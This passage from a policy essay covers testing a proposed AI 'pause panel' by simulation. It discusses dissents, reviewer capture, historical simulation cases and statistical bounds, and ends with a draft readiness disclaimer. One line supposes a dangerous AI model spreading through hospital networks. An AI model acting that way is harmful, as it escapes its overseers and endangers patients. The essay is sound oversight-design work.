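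Authors can answer a dissent by changing the conclusion, narrowing it or explaining why they stand by it. They should publish the answer separately and leave the dissent as written. If they find a factual mistake in the dissent, the dissenter may correct it or let the authors point it out in their reply.

The Millennium Challenge dispute includes a good example of such a correction. Van Riper complained that Blue made almost no attempt to influence Red's soldiers or the public. Staff later told him that Blue had made many attempts, but that for some reason nobody had passed them on to the Red team. The correction moved the fault from Blue's plan to the exercise, but it did not affect his point that the exercise could not show whether such attempts worked.

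### A model dissent

Suppose nine rehearsals of the pause panel used incidents that were still going on, and the authors conclude that "the panel can stop an ongoing incident within 72 hours". One of the reviewers might write:

> **Dissent from the conclusion that the panel can stop an ongoing incident**
>
> The study reports that the panel stopped training in seven of nine rehearsals. I read all nine logs and disagree with the conclusion for two reasons.
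>
> First, organisers gave unscripted hints in two of the seven successful runs. In run 2, an organiser asked member 4 about software accounts in hour 59 (entry 188), and the panel then reversed its trial vote. Run 8 contains a similar hint (entry 143). Without these runs, the panel succeeded in five of seven.
>
> Second, line 14 of the script told the company to obey any stop order within an hour. The rehearsals therefore show that the panel can vote to stop training. They do not show that training would stop.
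>
> I accept that the members had enough time to read the report, question staff and vote. I did not attend the organisers' meetings and do not know why they gave the hints.
>
> I would withdraw my first objection if new panels succeeded in both scenarios without hints. My second would require rehearsals in which the company may delay, refuse or go to court.
>
> The university that appointed me paid a fixed fee before I began. I have never worked for an AI company or invested in one.
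>
> *[Name, occupation and date]*

In their reply, the authors might accept the objection to run 2 but point out that in run 8 a member had requested the account records at entry 139, before the hint. They would therefore count six successes in eight runs. Readers can check both entries. The disagreement matters little, because the success rate is 78% in the original study, 71% in the dissent and 75% in the reply, and these differences are too small to detect with so few runs.

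The second objection matters far more. If the authors accept it, they should change their conclusion to "the panel can reach a vote to stop within 72 hours", so that a minister who reads only that sentence will know that the study did not test obedience.

### Manufactured doubt

A company that dislikes the panel could use dissents to make a sound study look controversial. It might pay four experts to object, and a hurried reader could conclude that the field is divided.

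A dissent must identify a claim, an entry and an effect on the result, so it isn't enough for an expert to write that "serious questions remain." The body that appointed the reviewers should check that each dissent has these parts, because authors who did the checking could reject a strong objection as incomplete. That body can also group dissents that make the same argument and print each one's funding at the top.

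A paid dissent may meet all these conditions and still be wrong. The researchers must then answer it in their reply, and readers have to compare the two. That takes work, but if the company published the objection elsewhere, readers would face it without a reply.

Readers should also not let doubt about one claim spread to the others. The model dissent, for example, gives them no reason to doubt that members can read a report and vote in 72 hours.

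### Captured reviewers

Reviewers who hope for another commission may go easy on the people who choose them. Janssen concedes that independence rules reduce this risk without removing it. In a field as small as AI oversight, the same few experts may also review one another's studies.

Reviewers are more likely to be independent if an outside body appoints them, their fees are fixed, and they cannot take follow-up work from the study's authors. Drawing reviewers by lot from a list of qualified people also helps, since nobody can then promise a favourable reviewer the next job. At least one reviewer could come from another field, such as hospital emergencies or aviation, and have no career in AI to protect.

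The appointing body could also test the reviewers by planting known faults, such as a missing log entry or a miscounted vote, in a copy of the study's materials. If the reviewers find only two of five planted faults, readers have good reason to think the reviewers missed real ones too. Finding all five would be mildly reassuring, but planted faults are probably easier to find than unknown ones. The body must reveal and remove the planted faults before anyone publishes.

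Reviewers can also be too harsh, especially if their reputation depends on finding faults. Majumdar and colleagues criticise red teams that try to collect as many clever failures as possible. A reviewer's fee should therefore not depend on how many faults they find, and the report should list the attacks the procedure survived.

### Fear of speaking openly

Published dissents, like published logs, may make people less candid. A player who expects to see "member 4 misunderstood the report" in print may ask fewer questions, and an engineer may not want an employer to read a dissent about how companies hide incidents.

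Participants can sign their statements by role. "Member 4" is enough for readers to find that member's entries in the log, and the appointing body can confirm privately who wrote the statement. External reviewers should normally give their names, because readers have to judge their independence.

Fear also makes silence weaker evidence that a study is sound. In the earlier example, reviewers who were free to dissent objected to 60% of unsound studies and 10% of sound ones. If they do not object, the probability that a study is unsound falls from 50% to 31%. Suppose instead that half of the reviewers with an objection are too afraid to publish it. Silence then lowers the probability only to 42%. A published objection still raises it to 86%, because fear has suppressed the same share of objections to sound and unsound studies.

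If a dissent relies on secret material, its author can write a public version and give the full one to reviewers bound by confidentiality. If even a public version is too dangerous to release, the study should state that a dissent exists, which conclusion it disputes, who is withholding it and on what date they will reconsider.

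## Cases in which a simulation stood in for a test

Officials in several fields have had to decide whether to rely on a simulation when they could not run the test they wanted. In the first three cases below, the US government used simulated results in formal decisions about a medical device, a nuclear warhead and a fighter aircraft. The last two cases concern nuclear inspections and pandemic plans, which more closely resemble the pause panel because they depend on people following a procedure.

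### A diabetes simulator in place of animals

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An artificial pancreas measures their blood sugar continuously, and its control program adjusts an insulin pump. A faulty program could give a dangerous dose, so developers need some evidence that a program is safe before they try it on patients. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these programs, according to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*.

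The simulator contains 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its builders drew the patients' characteristics from distributions that describe real patients. Equations track glucose from the stomach into the blood and calculate how insulin affects it. The simulator also adds the errors that real sensors and pumps make. Simulating one day of treatment takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so developers can try many meals and doses that would be too risky for a real person.

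The review reports that simulated results agreed with measurements from living subjects. Even so, *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in the simulator "does not guarantee" good performance in the body. It recommends using the simulator to test extreme situations, check that a control program is stable and discard approaches that work badly.

The version that the FDA accepted had a serious gap. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions left out how patients' response to insulin varies with the time of day. The same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added this variation, and its daily curves closely matched readings from patients' own monitors. In the terms of *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, this extended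 the simulator's domain of validity from one meal to several.

The FDA could accept such a gap because the simulator replaced only animal trials, which were a stand-in for patients. Developers still had to run human trials, where doctors could notice if a program behaved differently in the evening. The pause panel's designers could do something similar by using a software model to discard bad voting rules and then testing the remaining ones in a full rehearsal.

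### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States held its last full-scale underground nuclear test, named Divider, on 23 September 1992, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*. Its weapons laboratories have since had to assess ageing warheads without detonating them. A US statute published on GovInfo requires a programme for keeping the stockpile safe and reliable without underground testing.

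Simulation is a large part of that programme. *Stockpile Surveillance and Assessment* (2022), from NNSA, the agency responsible for the warheads, describes three kinds of evidence behind the agency's simulations: data from past underground tests, surveillance of the weapons in the stockpile, and new experiments. Engineers also replace the nuclear package in some weapons with measuring instruments and fly those weapons.

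The past tests give the laboratories something to check their simulations against, which the designers of a new procedure lack, but they show how the weapons behaved at the time. As parts age or engineers replace them, the weapons differ more from the ones tested. Surveillance can reveal a cracked or corroded part, but the laboratories then have to work out whether the damage matters, and for some faults they can do that only by simulation.

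The law also requires each laboratory head to use red teams that include experts from both of the other weapons laboratories, according to the text on Counsel Stack. It describes "dual validation" teams, whose members come from a laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. These teams have access to all the surveillance and underground test data, and they run their own calculations and experiments.

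These reviewers have the access that an external reviewer of the pause panel would need, and the means to rerun calculations. They are less independent than an external reviewer would be, because all three laboratories belong to the same weapons programme. A red team also reports to the head of the laboratory whose work it challenges, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*. Secrecy makes this lack of independence hard to avoid, since few people outside the laboratories have both the knowledge and the clearance.

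By 1 December each year, the responsible officials, including the laboratory heads, must state whether any underground test is necessary to resolve a problem they have found. Under the provision on GovInfo, an official who thinks a test is necessary must identify it and explain why nothing else would resolve the problem. The report must also list tests that might be useful but are not necessary. An official therefore cannot let simulations replace testing for another year by saying nothing.

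NNSA stated in 2022 that the laboratory directors had certified for 25 years that no test was needed. Outsiders cannot check that judgement, because the data are secret and nobody has exploded a warhead for comparison. The directors may also set a high bar for calling a test "necessary", because a test would end a long moratorium. The yearly certification is still worth copying. A body that relies on a simulation of the pause panel could be required to declare each year whether a live trial has become necessary and, if so, which part it should test.

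### Air defences that no test range could reproduce

The F-35 fighter had to complete operational tests before the Pentagon approved full-rate production. In September 2019, testers finished the real flights required at a range in Nevada, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. The plan also required 64 missions against modern air defences in what DOT&E called "realistic densities". Test ranges could not reproduce those defences, so pilots flew the missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a set of networked simulators.

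DOT&E reports that, to validate the simulation, analysts compared its components and the whole simulated aircraft with F-35 flight-test data. GTRI, a university research institute, analysed both sets of data and reported discrepancies. Such comparisons can show that a simulated radar behaves like the real one against the threats available on a range. They give less support for the simulation's results when many modern threats operate together, which was the reason for using a simulation. Singh and colleagues' warning that evidence for separate channels doesn't add up to evidence for the whole applies here too.

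Validation also took much longer than planned. In 2015 the programme office took the work away from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, and started a government-run simulation, which was more than three years late by 2020. In 2022, DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* still described the completion date as at risk, because the team might find more faults and the checks might take longer.

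The pilots completed the 64 missions on 21 September 2023. By then the manufacturer had produced more than 900 F-35s, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Formal approval for full-rate production came only in March 2024, after the test office's report. A bad result could still have led to changes in software or tactics, but it would have come too late to prevent those aircraft from being built. A ministry that commissions a study of the pause panel should make sure that the results arrive before it appoints the members and announces the launch.

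The final test report is classified, according to DOT&E, so the public can't judge how well the simulation worked. Some later evidence is public, including DOT&E's *Assessment of Post-IOT&E F-35 Block 4 Operational Testing*, which used records from the American fleet to show that the aircraft's reliability and availability remained below what the services expected. The 64 simulated missions were unlikely to show how often real aircraft would be out of service for maintenance.

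### Inspecting a nuclear test that never happened

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear test explosions and provides for inspections on the territory of a suspected violator. It is not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) explains that eight had not done so at the time of writing, and Russia has since withdrawn its ratification, bringing the number to nine. Until they all ratify, no country can request an inspection, so the inspectors, like the pause panel, have powers that are written down but not yet in effect.

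The procedure laid down in the treaty runs as follows:

1. A member state requests an inspection, usually because instruments have picked up something suspicious.
2. The Executive Council decides within 96 hours, and at least 30 of its 51 members must agree.
3. Up to 40 inspectors arrive no later than six days after the council receives the request, and search an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres.
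4. They report after 25 days. Unless the council stops them, they continue with more intrusive techniques. An inspection can last up to 130 days.
5. The inspectors present their findings, and the member states judge whether anyone broke the treaty.

The CTBTO, which is preparing for the treaty's entry into force, rehearsed most of this in Jordan from 3 November to 9 December 2014. Mackby attended as a technical observer. The exercise cost $20 million, and the European Union and ten countries contributed half of that in money, equipment and services.

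In the scenario, the invented state of Alluvia accused its neighbour Maridia of a nuclear test after a magnitude 4 tremor and the detection of xenon-133, a radioactive gas. Maridia answered that the tremor was an earthquake and the gas came from a factory making medical isotopes. Experts from seven countries, some with long experience of nuclear testing, wrote the scenario and kept it from the inspectors. They considered 150 possible locations, set off three chemical explosions to create tremors, and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them. *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016) reports that they also planted pipes and borehole casings for the inspectors to detect.

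The inspectors marked 29 areas of interest and within ten days were concentrating on two, an old quarry and a site with a locked door in a hillside. The people playing Maridia obstructed them with some skill, holding up the drilling probes for a few days, declaring part of the quarry off-limits, and blaming a trace of radioactive iodine on a spill from a groundwater study. The inspectors still found xenon and argon in soil gas from the quarry, which experts considered strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, though Maridia never admitted to one.

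#### What the exercise revealed

Some of the most useful problems were unscripted. Rodents gnawed through cables almost every day and destroyed some data. When an inspector wiped a pipe for a sample, its cap came off in his hand, and Maridia's representative threatened to bar the team from the site because nobody had asked permission. The designer of a software simulation would probably not have included either problem.

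Experts also told Mackby about weaknesses in the team's work. Some inspectors missed obvious signs, travel took longer than the team had estimated, and the team collected too few samples. A camera and some radiation detectors malfunctioned, probably because staff had not run the equipment often enough while it was in storage. Each of these problems has a clear remedy, and a failure in the 2014 desert exercise did far less harm than one during a real inspection would.

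#### What the exercise left out

The exercise began after the council's vote and ended before any government had to judge the findings. It therefore couldn't test whether 30 countries would approve an inspection of a powerful neighbour within 96 hours, or agree afterwards that the neighbour had cheated. Those two steps are the most similar to the pause panel's vote, and would probably face the strongest political pressure.

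The organisers also shortened the first phase from 25 days to ten. The gases they added to the samples tested the laboratory, but not whether gas from a real explosion would have reached the surface. Mackby notes that a fully contained explosion might leak no gas. Even the least artificial exercise has such limits. De Silva (2025), in *Bridging the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*, points out that organisers can choose a convenient site and make arrangements in advance, whereas real inspectors would have to make those arrangements under strict deadlines. The organisers' planned interventions also shift the inspectors' attention, although he considers them necessary.

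Before the exercise in Jordan, the CTBTO had tested individual techniques in several countries and held a smaller exercise in 2008 at a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. There has still been no real inspection under the treaty to compare these tests and exercises with.

#### Two verdicts on Jordan

In CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, John Walker, who led the evaluation team, gave a preliminary verdict that the exercise was a success "on its own terms" and an improvement on 2008. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2015* (2016), the organisation's inspection work that year centred on evaluating the exercise, and the evaluation helped shape a plan for 2016 to 2019.

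Lassina Zerbo, then head of the organisation, had gone much further on 18 November, when the inspectors were still in the first phase of their search. Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* quotes his statement that the exercise, combined with the detection of three North Korean tests, "proves that we're ready to detect any type of nuclear test explosion". The organisation's worldwide network of monitoring stations had detected the North Korean tests, so their detection was not evidence about inspections. The network also cannot detect all small explosions, the ones for which inspections matter most. Zerbo's successor, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a Russian newspaper interview of November 2026, that it reliably detects explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more and will never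 detect those close to zero.

#### Namibia, 2026

The CTBTO first planned the third large exercise for Sri Lanka in 2025 but held it in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reported about 250 experts, 150 tonnes of equipment and a group of external evaluators. Outside experts again wrote the scenario, and this time the plan included a peer review of it. Floyd told Chernenko that role-players represented both the inspected state and the states requesting the inspection, and that the realism was useful because nobody can foresee everything on paper.

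Summers and Bramnik, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, compare the three exercises on the 17 techniques that the treaty allows. Fourteen were fully available for the Namibia exercise. Drilling, which neither earlier exercise had included, was still only a concept. The entry on argon-37, one of the gases that exposed Maridia, is the most instructive. The Jordan exercise had depended on member states' support to measure the gas, and 12 years later the CTBTO was still developing its own way to measure it in the field. A rehearsal can succeed with borrowed equipment that might not be available in an emergency. The pause panel could have the same problem if a friendly company lent it engineers for the rehearsal.

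The evaluation of Jordan took most of a year, so a full verdict on Namibia may not appear before late 2027.

### A pandemic exercise and the pandemic that followed

Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a deadly influenza outbreak, tested the British government's plans in 2016. According to Peters in *Lloyd*, a local-government magazine article, its final report found the country's preparedness "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". COVID-19 arrived about three years later and provided a kind of real-world check that no other case here has had.

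The general verdict proved correct, although it was broad enough that many different failures would have confirmed it. The exercise could not reveal a fault in its own premise. The government used its influenza plan to shape its early response to a different virus, and Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, later said she regretted relying on it. Because Cygnus also assumed influenza, the players had no reason to ask what they would do if the plan were for the wrong disease. In the terms used for the pause panel, the type of disease was a factor that nobody had listed, and it was the same in every run.

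The official inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It drew on more than 200 witness statements and found a "failure to learn sufficiently" from past exercises and outbreaks, as quoted in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. According to Peters, the inquiry heard that central government had kept the findings of Cygnus from local councils, which may partly explain this failure.

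Several of its recommendations would change how governments run exercises:

- The four UK governments should hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. It should cover every stage, from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years, and consider how to help vulnerable people.
- Each government should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it.
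- A single online archive should hold all the reports and plans for everyone involved in emergency planning.
- External red teams should regularly challenge the evidence, policies and advice that officials use.

The last two appear in Patient Safety Learning's summary, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1* (2024), and the wording on several waves comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*. Publication would have let local councils see the findings from Cygnus. A red team might have questioned the focus on influenza, which would have gone unchallenged in a better-run influenza exercise. Neither publication nor a red team can force a government to act, but if there is an action plan with a deadline, outsiders can at least see when it hasn't.

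The F-35 production decision could not formally go ahead until the simulated missions had been run. No comparable decision seems to have depended on Cygnus, so officials could accept its finding and leave the plan largely unchanged.

### Did validation and a later check make the difference?

| Case | Test that was unavailable | What the simulation replaced | What validated it | Who reviewed it | What was still required |
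|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes simulator | Trying an unproven program on patients | Animal trials | Measurements from living subjects | The FDA | Human trials |
| Nuclear stockpile | Exploding a warhead | Underground tests | Past tests, surveillance, new experiments | Teams from the other weapons laboratories | Surveillance, and a yearly statement on whether a test is needed |
| F-35 | Missions against dense modern air defences | 64 of the operational test missions | Flight-test data | The Pentagon's test office, with outside analysts | Further operational testing and fleet records |
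| Nuclear inspection | An inspection under a treaty in force | Nothing yet | Trials of individual techniques | An evaluation team, including outsiders | Entry into force and a first real inspection |
| Cygnus | A severe pandemic | Nothing | The pandemic, in part and too late | The inquiry, eight years later | Action on the findings |

A plausible hypothesis is that officials accept a simulation in place of a test when they have data to validate it and when a later test or continued monitoring could catch its errors. The first three cases fit this hypothesis. The last two neither support nor contradict it, because nobody formally accepted those exercises as a substitute for a test. The European rules on driverless vehicles also fit, since they require simulated results to correspond to physical test results and still require some track tests.

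How well the hypothesis fits these cases depends on what counts as a later check. If the check must test what the simulation replaced, only the diabetes case fits. Human trials test whether the program controls a patient's glucose safely, as the diabetes simulator did. Surveillance of a warhead can find a damaged part but cannot show that the weapon would explode as intended, and fleet records don't show how an F-35 would fare against a modern air force.

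Officials may instead have accepted simulation for the stockpile and the F-35 because they had no practical alternative, and then paid for the best validation they could get. In both cases, the government was going to make its decisions with or without a perfect test.

The histories of the individual simulators give some evidence that validation mattered in its own right. The Pentagon's test office delayed the F-35 trials for years while analysts finished the validation checks, even though hundreds of the aircraft were already flying. The five cases don't isolate the effect of a later check in the same way, because none of them combined good validation data with no prospect of a later check.

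The five cases were also chosen because they are well documented and seemed relevant, and they include no simulation that officials rejected. If regulators have turned down many simulators with equally good data, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, and these cases would not show it. A better study would take every simulation submitted to one regulator in place of a test and compare those it accepted with those it refused.

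## Why the study must disclaim readiness for high-stakes use

When the FDA let a diabetes simulator replace animal trials, human trials were still to come. The weapons laboratories still inspect the warheads they simulate. The pause panel's designers would have no such check before the first real incident, so even if their study meets all four requirements, it must state that its results do not show readiness for high-stakes use.

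### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes if an error could do severe harm that nobody could undo in time. If the panel stops a harmless training run, the company loses money but can resume from a saved copy of the model. But a later vote could not reverse the harm to patients if the panel failed to stop a model that was spreading through hospital networks.

Drafters can revise a deadline later, but if a minister disbands the regulator's emergency team because the panel exists, the panel has to work the first time. Keeping a backup lowers the stakes, because the regulator can still order a stop if the panel's vote fails.

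The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure causes and how often incidents occur. If there are ten incidents a year, a panel that fails in 6% of incidents has a 46% chance of failing at least once that year. That may be tolerable if a failure means some lost files, but not if it means deaths. Researchers can report how low a rate their evidence supports, but a government has to decide what rate is acceptable.

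### From simulated failures to real ones

Calling a procedure ready for high-stakes use means claiming that its failure rate in the field is acceptably low. A simulation study measures the failure rate in simulation, which can be used to bound the field rate only if we know how much the two could differ. We cannot know that without field data, so the study cannot support a claim of readiness.

If a procedure never fails in n independent runs, its simulated failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 runs the bound is 1%, because a procedure with a true rate of 1% would get through 300 runs without failing only about 5% of the time. A bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. Software can complete that many runs quickly, but 300 full, back-to-back 96-hour rehearsals would take more than three years. Nine rehearsals without a failure would lower the bound only to 28%.

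The bound for the field depends on two further quantities. Let p be the bound on the simulated failure rate, and u the share of real situations that lie outside the study's scenarios. Let d be the amount by which the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one inside those scenarios. In the worst case, the procedure fails in every situation outside them, so:

field failure rate ≤ (1 − u)(p + d) + u

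| Runs without a failure | p | u | d | Bound on field failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 0 | 6.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 10 points | 15.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 10 points | 14.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 20% | 10 points | 28.8% |

Increasing the number of runs a hundredfold lowers the bound by only one percentage point, and the 95% confidence applies only to p. The values of u and d in the table are invented, and a real study would have to guess at least one of them.

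Researchers can partly estimate u before the panel exists by checking whether records of real incidents fit the study's scenarios. If 60 incidents all fit, u is probably below 5%, provided that future incidents resemble the recorded ones and that companies have not hidden the strangest. Researchers cannot estimate d this way, because it depends on how real members and companies behave under the panel's rules. It also covers any difference between the study's mix of incidents and the real mix, for example if most incidents in the study are contained but most real ones are spreading. If the simulation is harsher than reality, d could be negative, but showing this would require the same missing data.

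Singh and colleagues list six kinds of assumption that connect a test to a claim about deployment. Their "coverage" corresponds to u, while "fidelity" and "transfer" both affect d. The other three concern what the monitors can observe, how the test limits harm, and who may review the evidence. Singh and colleagues say that people repeatedly make the mistake of reading a bounded test as a guarantee about deployment.

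### Why 300 runs may count as 28

The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of three scenarios repeated 100 times each. Repeating a scenario shows how much its results vary by chance, but the incident, the report and the company's tactics stay the same. If the designers drew the three scenarios at random and the panel succeeded in every run, it could still fail in up to 63% of the scenarios they might have drawn.

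Survey statisticians have a formula for the approximate number of independent observations in a clustered sample:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs carry only as much information as about 28 independent runs, and the bound on the simulated failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 10%. Using 300 different scenarios would remove this problem, but the scenarios could still share a fault if one team wrote them all.

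### What institutions face outside a simulation

For a procedure that people operate, d may be large and may grow. Real members might face a lawsuit, as well as a government that wants training to continue and can decline to reappoint them. A facilitator's letter saying "the minister is concerned" is a weak substitute for that pressure. The organisers of a simulation can also have a judge rule within the hour, whereas a real court might suspend the stop order for weeks while it hears the case.

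Companies would also learn from one incident to the next. Suppose every company accepts the panel's members in the first ten incidents, but in the eleventh a company challenges four of them and delays the vote past the deadline. Other companies' lawyers will soon know the tactic, so the ten earlier successes are a poor guide to the twelfth incident. A simulation in which each run starts afresh omits this learning.

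A run of real successes can mislead in a similar way. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. By the calculation above, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

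### NASA's warning labels

When people use a simulation outside its permissible uses or its domains of verification and validation, the warning that NASA requires has to name the type of limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences for the results. If the pause panel's simulation has matched real call-outs only on weekdays, the label might read:

> The simulation has been validated only for weekday call-outs. Three of these nine runs begin on a Saturday, and in those it probably assembles the members too quickly, by an unknown number of hours.

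Reports to decision-makers must also warn of broken assumptions, error messages, problems in setting up the simulation and any waived requirements, with at least a rough estimate of each one's effect. They must also say if the records needed to judge these matters are missing. They must describe the uncertainty in the results or state clearly that no estimate of it exists. A software study could honestly report only that it has no such estimate for whether companies would obey the panel.

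These rules are a good model for a readiness disclaimer because they require details that differ from one study to the next. However, they don't stop decision-makers from acting on a labelled result.

### The US rule on testing weapons

US law is stricter for major weapons. Under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, a weapon cannot go beyond a small initial production run until it has completed an operational test. An assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count. The definition published on GovInfo requires a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the test unless they would have the same role in combat. The word "exclusively"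 allows simulation to be used alongside real trials, as with the F-35.

*Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a report by a National Academies expert panel, strongly endorsed the rule. Engineers usually build a simulation of a weapon before they have much experience operating it, using data from similar systems, older components or early tests. The simulation therefore often misses failures that appear only in operation. The same applies to the pause panel, whose designers have even less experience and data to work from.

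The rule has not stopped people from trying to substitute models for tests. According to the contracting website Wifcon, congressional negotiators on a defence bill complained that programmes were replacing real-world testing with models that nobody had verified, validated and accredited. Their remedy was to give the military's test organisations access to all the data from those checks.

In December 2025, Congress exempted some military programmes from initial operational testing, so the ban on relying on simulation alone no longer applies to them. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes the exemption as an alternative pathway for new military capabilities. It covers programmes that the defence secretary designates, and new programmes for software and certain hardware. Instead of the test, the law requires a plan for collecting data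 throughout a programme's life and encourages continuous collection from prototypes and weapons already in service. For programmes that the Pentagon's test director oversees, the director evaluates the data independently and has access to all of it, but cannot insist on a particular test.

This approach may suit software that changes every month. It is a weaker precedent for emergency procedures, because a panel for rare disasters does not produce the steady flow of data that a weapon in daily use does.

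A weapon can wait for its field test, but if a rule copied from the original statute required the panel to pass one before it received any powers, the panel could never start. The rule should instead let the government adopt the panel but restrict how far anyone may rely on it after a simulation.

### A benchmark that limits its own claim

*EmbodiedGovBench*, the robot benchmark described earlier, also includes a disclaimer. Qin and colleagues tested four simulated robot planners in 125 household scenarios. The planner with added governance checks scored 0.94 out of 1 on their combined measure, and the others scored between 0.58 and 0.72. A hurried buyer could easily misread the 0.94 as meaning that the planner is 94% ready for use.

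Qin and colleagues tell readers to treat the benchmark score as a measure of performance under controlled disturbances, "not as a direct predictor of deployment readiness". They say this would change with long-term studies that compare the rankings with incident rates, audit findings and legal compliance after deployment. The benchmark does not assess whether the organisation running a robot would use it responsibly. Qin and colleagues also warn that developers might train systems to score well without making them any easier to govern. About a fifth of the scenarios have no fully correct action, partly to make such gaming harder.

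Qin and colleagues also caution that all four planners scored almost perfectly on recovering from failures because the scenarios were too easy. This caveat is more useful than a general warning because readers learn which scores to distrust and why.

The readiness warning is hard to find because it appears in a discussion of limitations but not in the abstract or conclusion. It also doesn't name any decision that people shouldn't use the score for.

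### A disclaimer for the pause panel

The following draft is for the nine rehearsals criticised in the model dissent. If a procedure fails twice in nine independent runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is 55%, with 95% confidence.

> This study does not show that the pause panel is ready for high-stakes use. The panel voted to stop training within 72 hours in seven of nine rehearsals, but organisers gave unscripted hints in two of the seven. Even if the hints made no difference, the panel could fail in up to 55% of rehearsals like these, and we have no estimate of how often it would fail in a real incident. Drafters may use the results to judge whether members have enough time to read a report, question staff and vote, to improve the reporting form, and to choose situations for further rehearsals. Nobody should use the results to justify removing another safeguard, to let a training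 run continue that would otherwise stop, or to state how often the panel will stop a dangerous model. We did not test whether a company would obey a stop order, because our script required the company to obey. We also did not test contained incidents, two incidents at once, court action against the panel, or companies that had learned from earlier cases. We will narrow this warning if the panel votes on time in 60 consecutive real incidents, which would suggest that it misses fewer than 5% of its deadlines in incidents of that kind. We will withdraw the statement about obedience only after companies have obeyed real orders that cost them money, including orders they contested. Neither result would show that the panel can handle an incident more serious than those on record. This disclaimer applies to version 1 of the rules, and any change to the deadlines, the membership or the voting rule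 requires a new assessment.

Naming permitted uses keeps the disclaimer from discouraging people with a good use for the results. The list of excluded uses is more important, because a minister may not realise that disbanding an emergency team relies on a failure rate nobody has measured. Setting in advance the conditions for lifting the warning prevents supporters from dropping it after a few easy cases and opponents from demanding more evidence indefinitely.

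### Steps towards a field test

After the software runs and tabletop exercises, the panel's designers can make the procedure real one part at a time.

| Step | What becomes real | What it can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rehearsal | Staff, equipment and working hours | Time needed, misread rules, fatigue | Response to real incidents and real losses |
| Shadow operation | Incidents and company reports | Missed deadlines, share of incidents outside the scenarios | Obedience, pressure on members whose votes count |
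| Reversible pilot | Stop orders, costs and legal challenges | Obedience in limited cases | Performance in the gravest incidents |

In shadow operation, the panel receives reports of real incidents and votes within 72 hours, but its votes have no force. If the 80 incidents California's attorney general mentioned had all met the panel's trigger, and a shadow panel had voted on time in each, the upper bound on its rate of missed deadlines would be about 4%. Companies may refuse to share reports with a body without powers, or share only the harmless ones, so the government might have to make reporting compulsory first. Members who see an urgent danger must also be free to warn the regulator. The organisers should log any warning, because it could change what happens next.

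A reversible pilot gives the panel binding power over a few training runs for a limited time. The company regularly saves copies of the model so it can resume training after a mistaken stop. To limit the harm if the panel fails to order a stop when it should, the company and the regulator keep all their existing powers and duties, and a named official can order a stop without the panel.

That official also needs a separate route to the people who run the computers. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that a robot's emergency stop gives no independent protection if its command has to wait in the same blocked queue as other commands. If the official's order had to go through the same company lawyer who was holding up the panel's order, the backup would fail too.

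Singh and colleagues also recommend stating, before each move to a new stage, which assumption the move tests and which controls limit the added risk. No stage replaces the others. For example, a pilot with three incidents would reveal more about obedience than any simulation, but it could not cover every pair of conditions.

Even a successful pilot would provide evidence slowly. If the panel made 20 binding decisions a year without a failure, it would need 15 years to bring the upper bound on its failure rate down to 1%, and few of those decisions would concern the gravest incidents. The disclaimer may have to stay permanently for those incidents. A government can instead add a second safeguard. If the panel and the regulator each failed 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would fail in only 0.25% of incidents. But a misleading company report could make both fail, so the regulator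 should have its own source of information.

### Warnings that nobody reads

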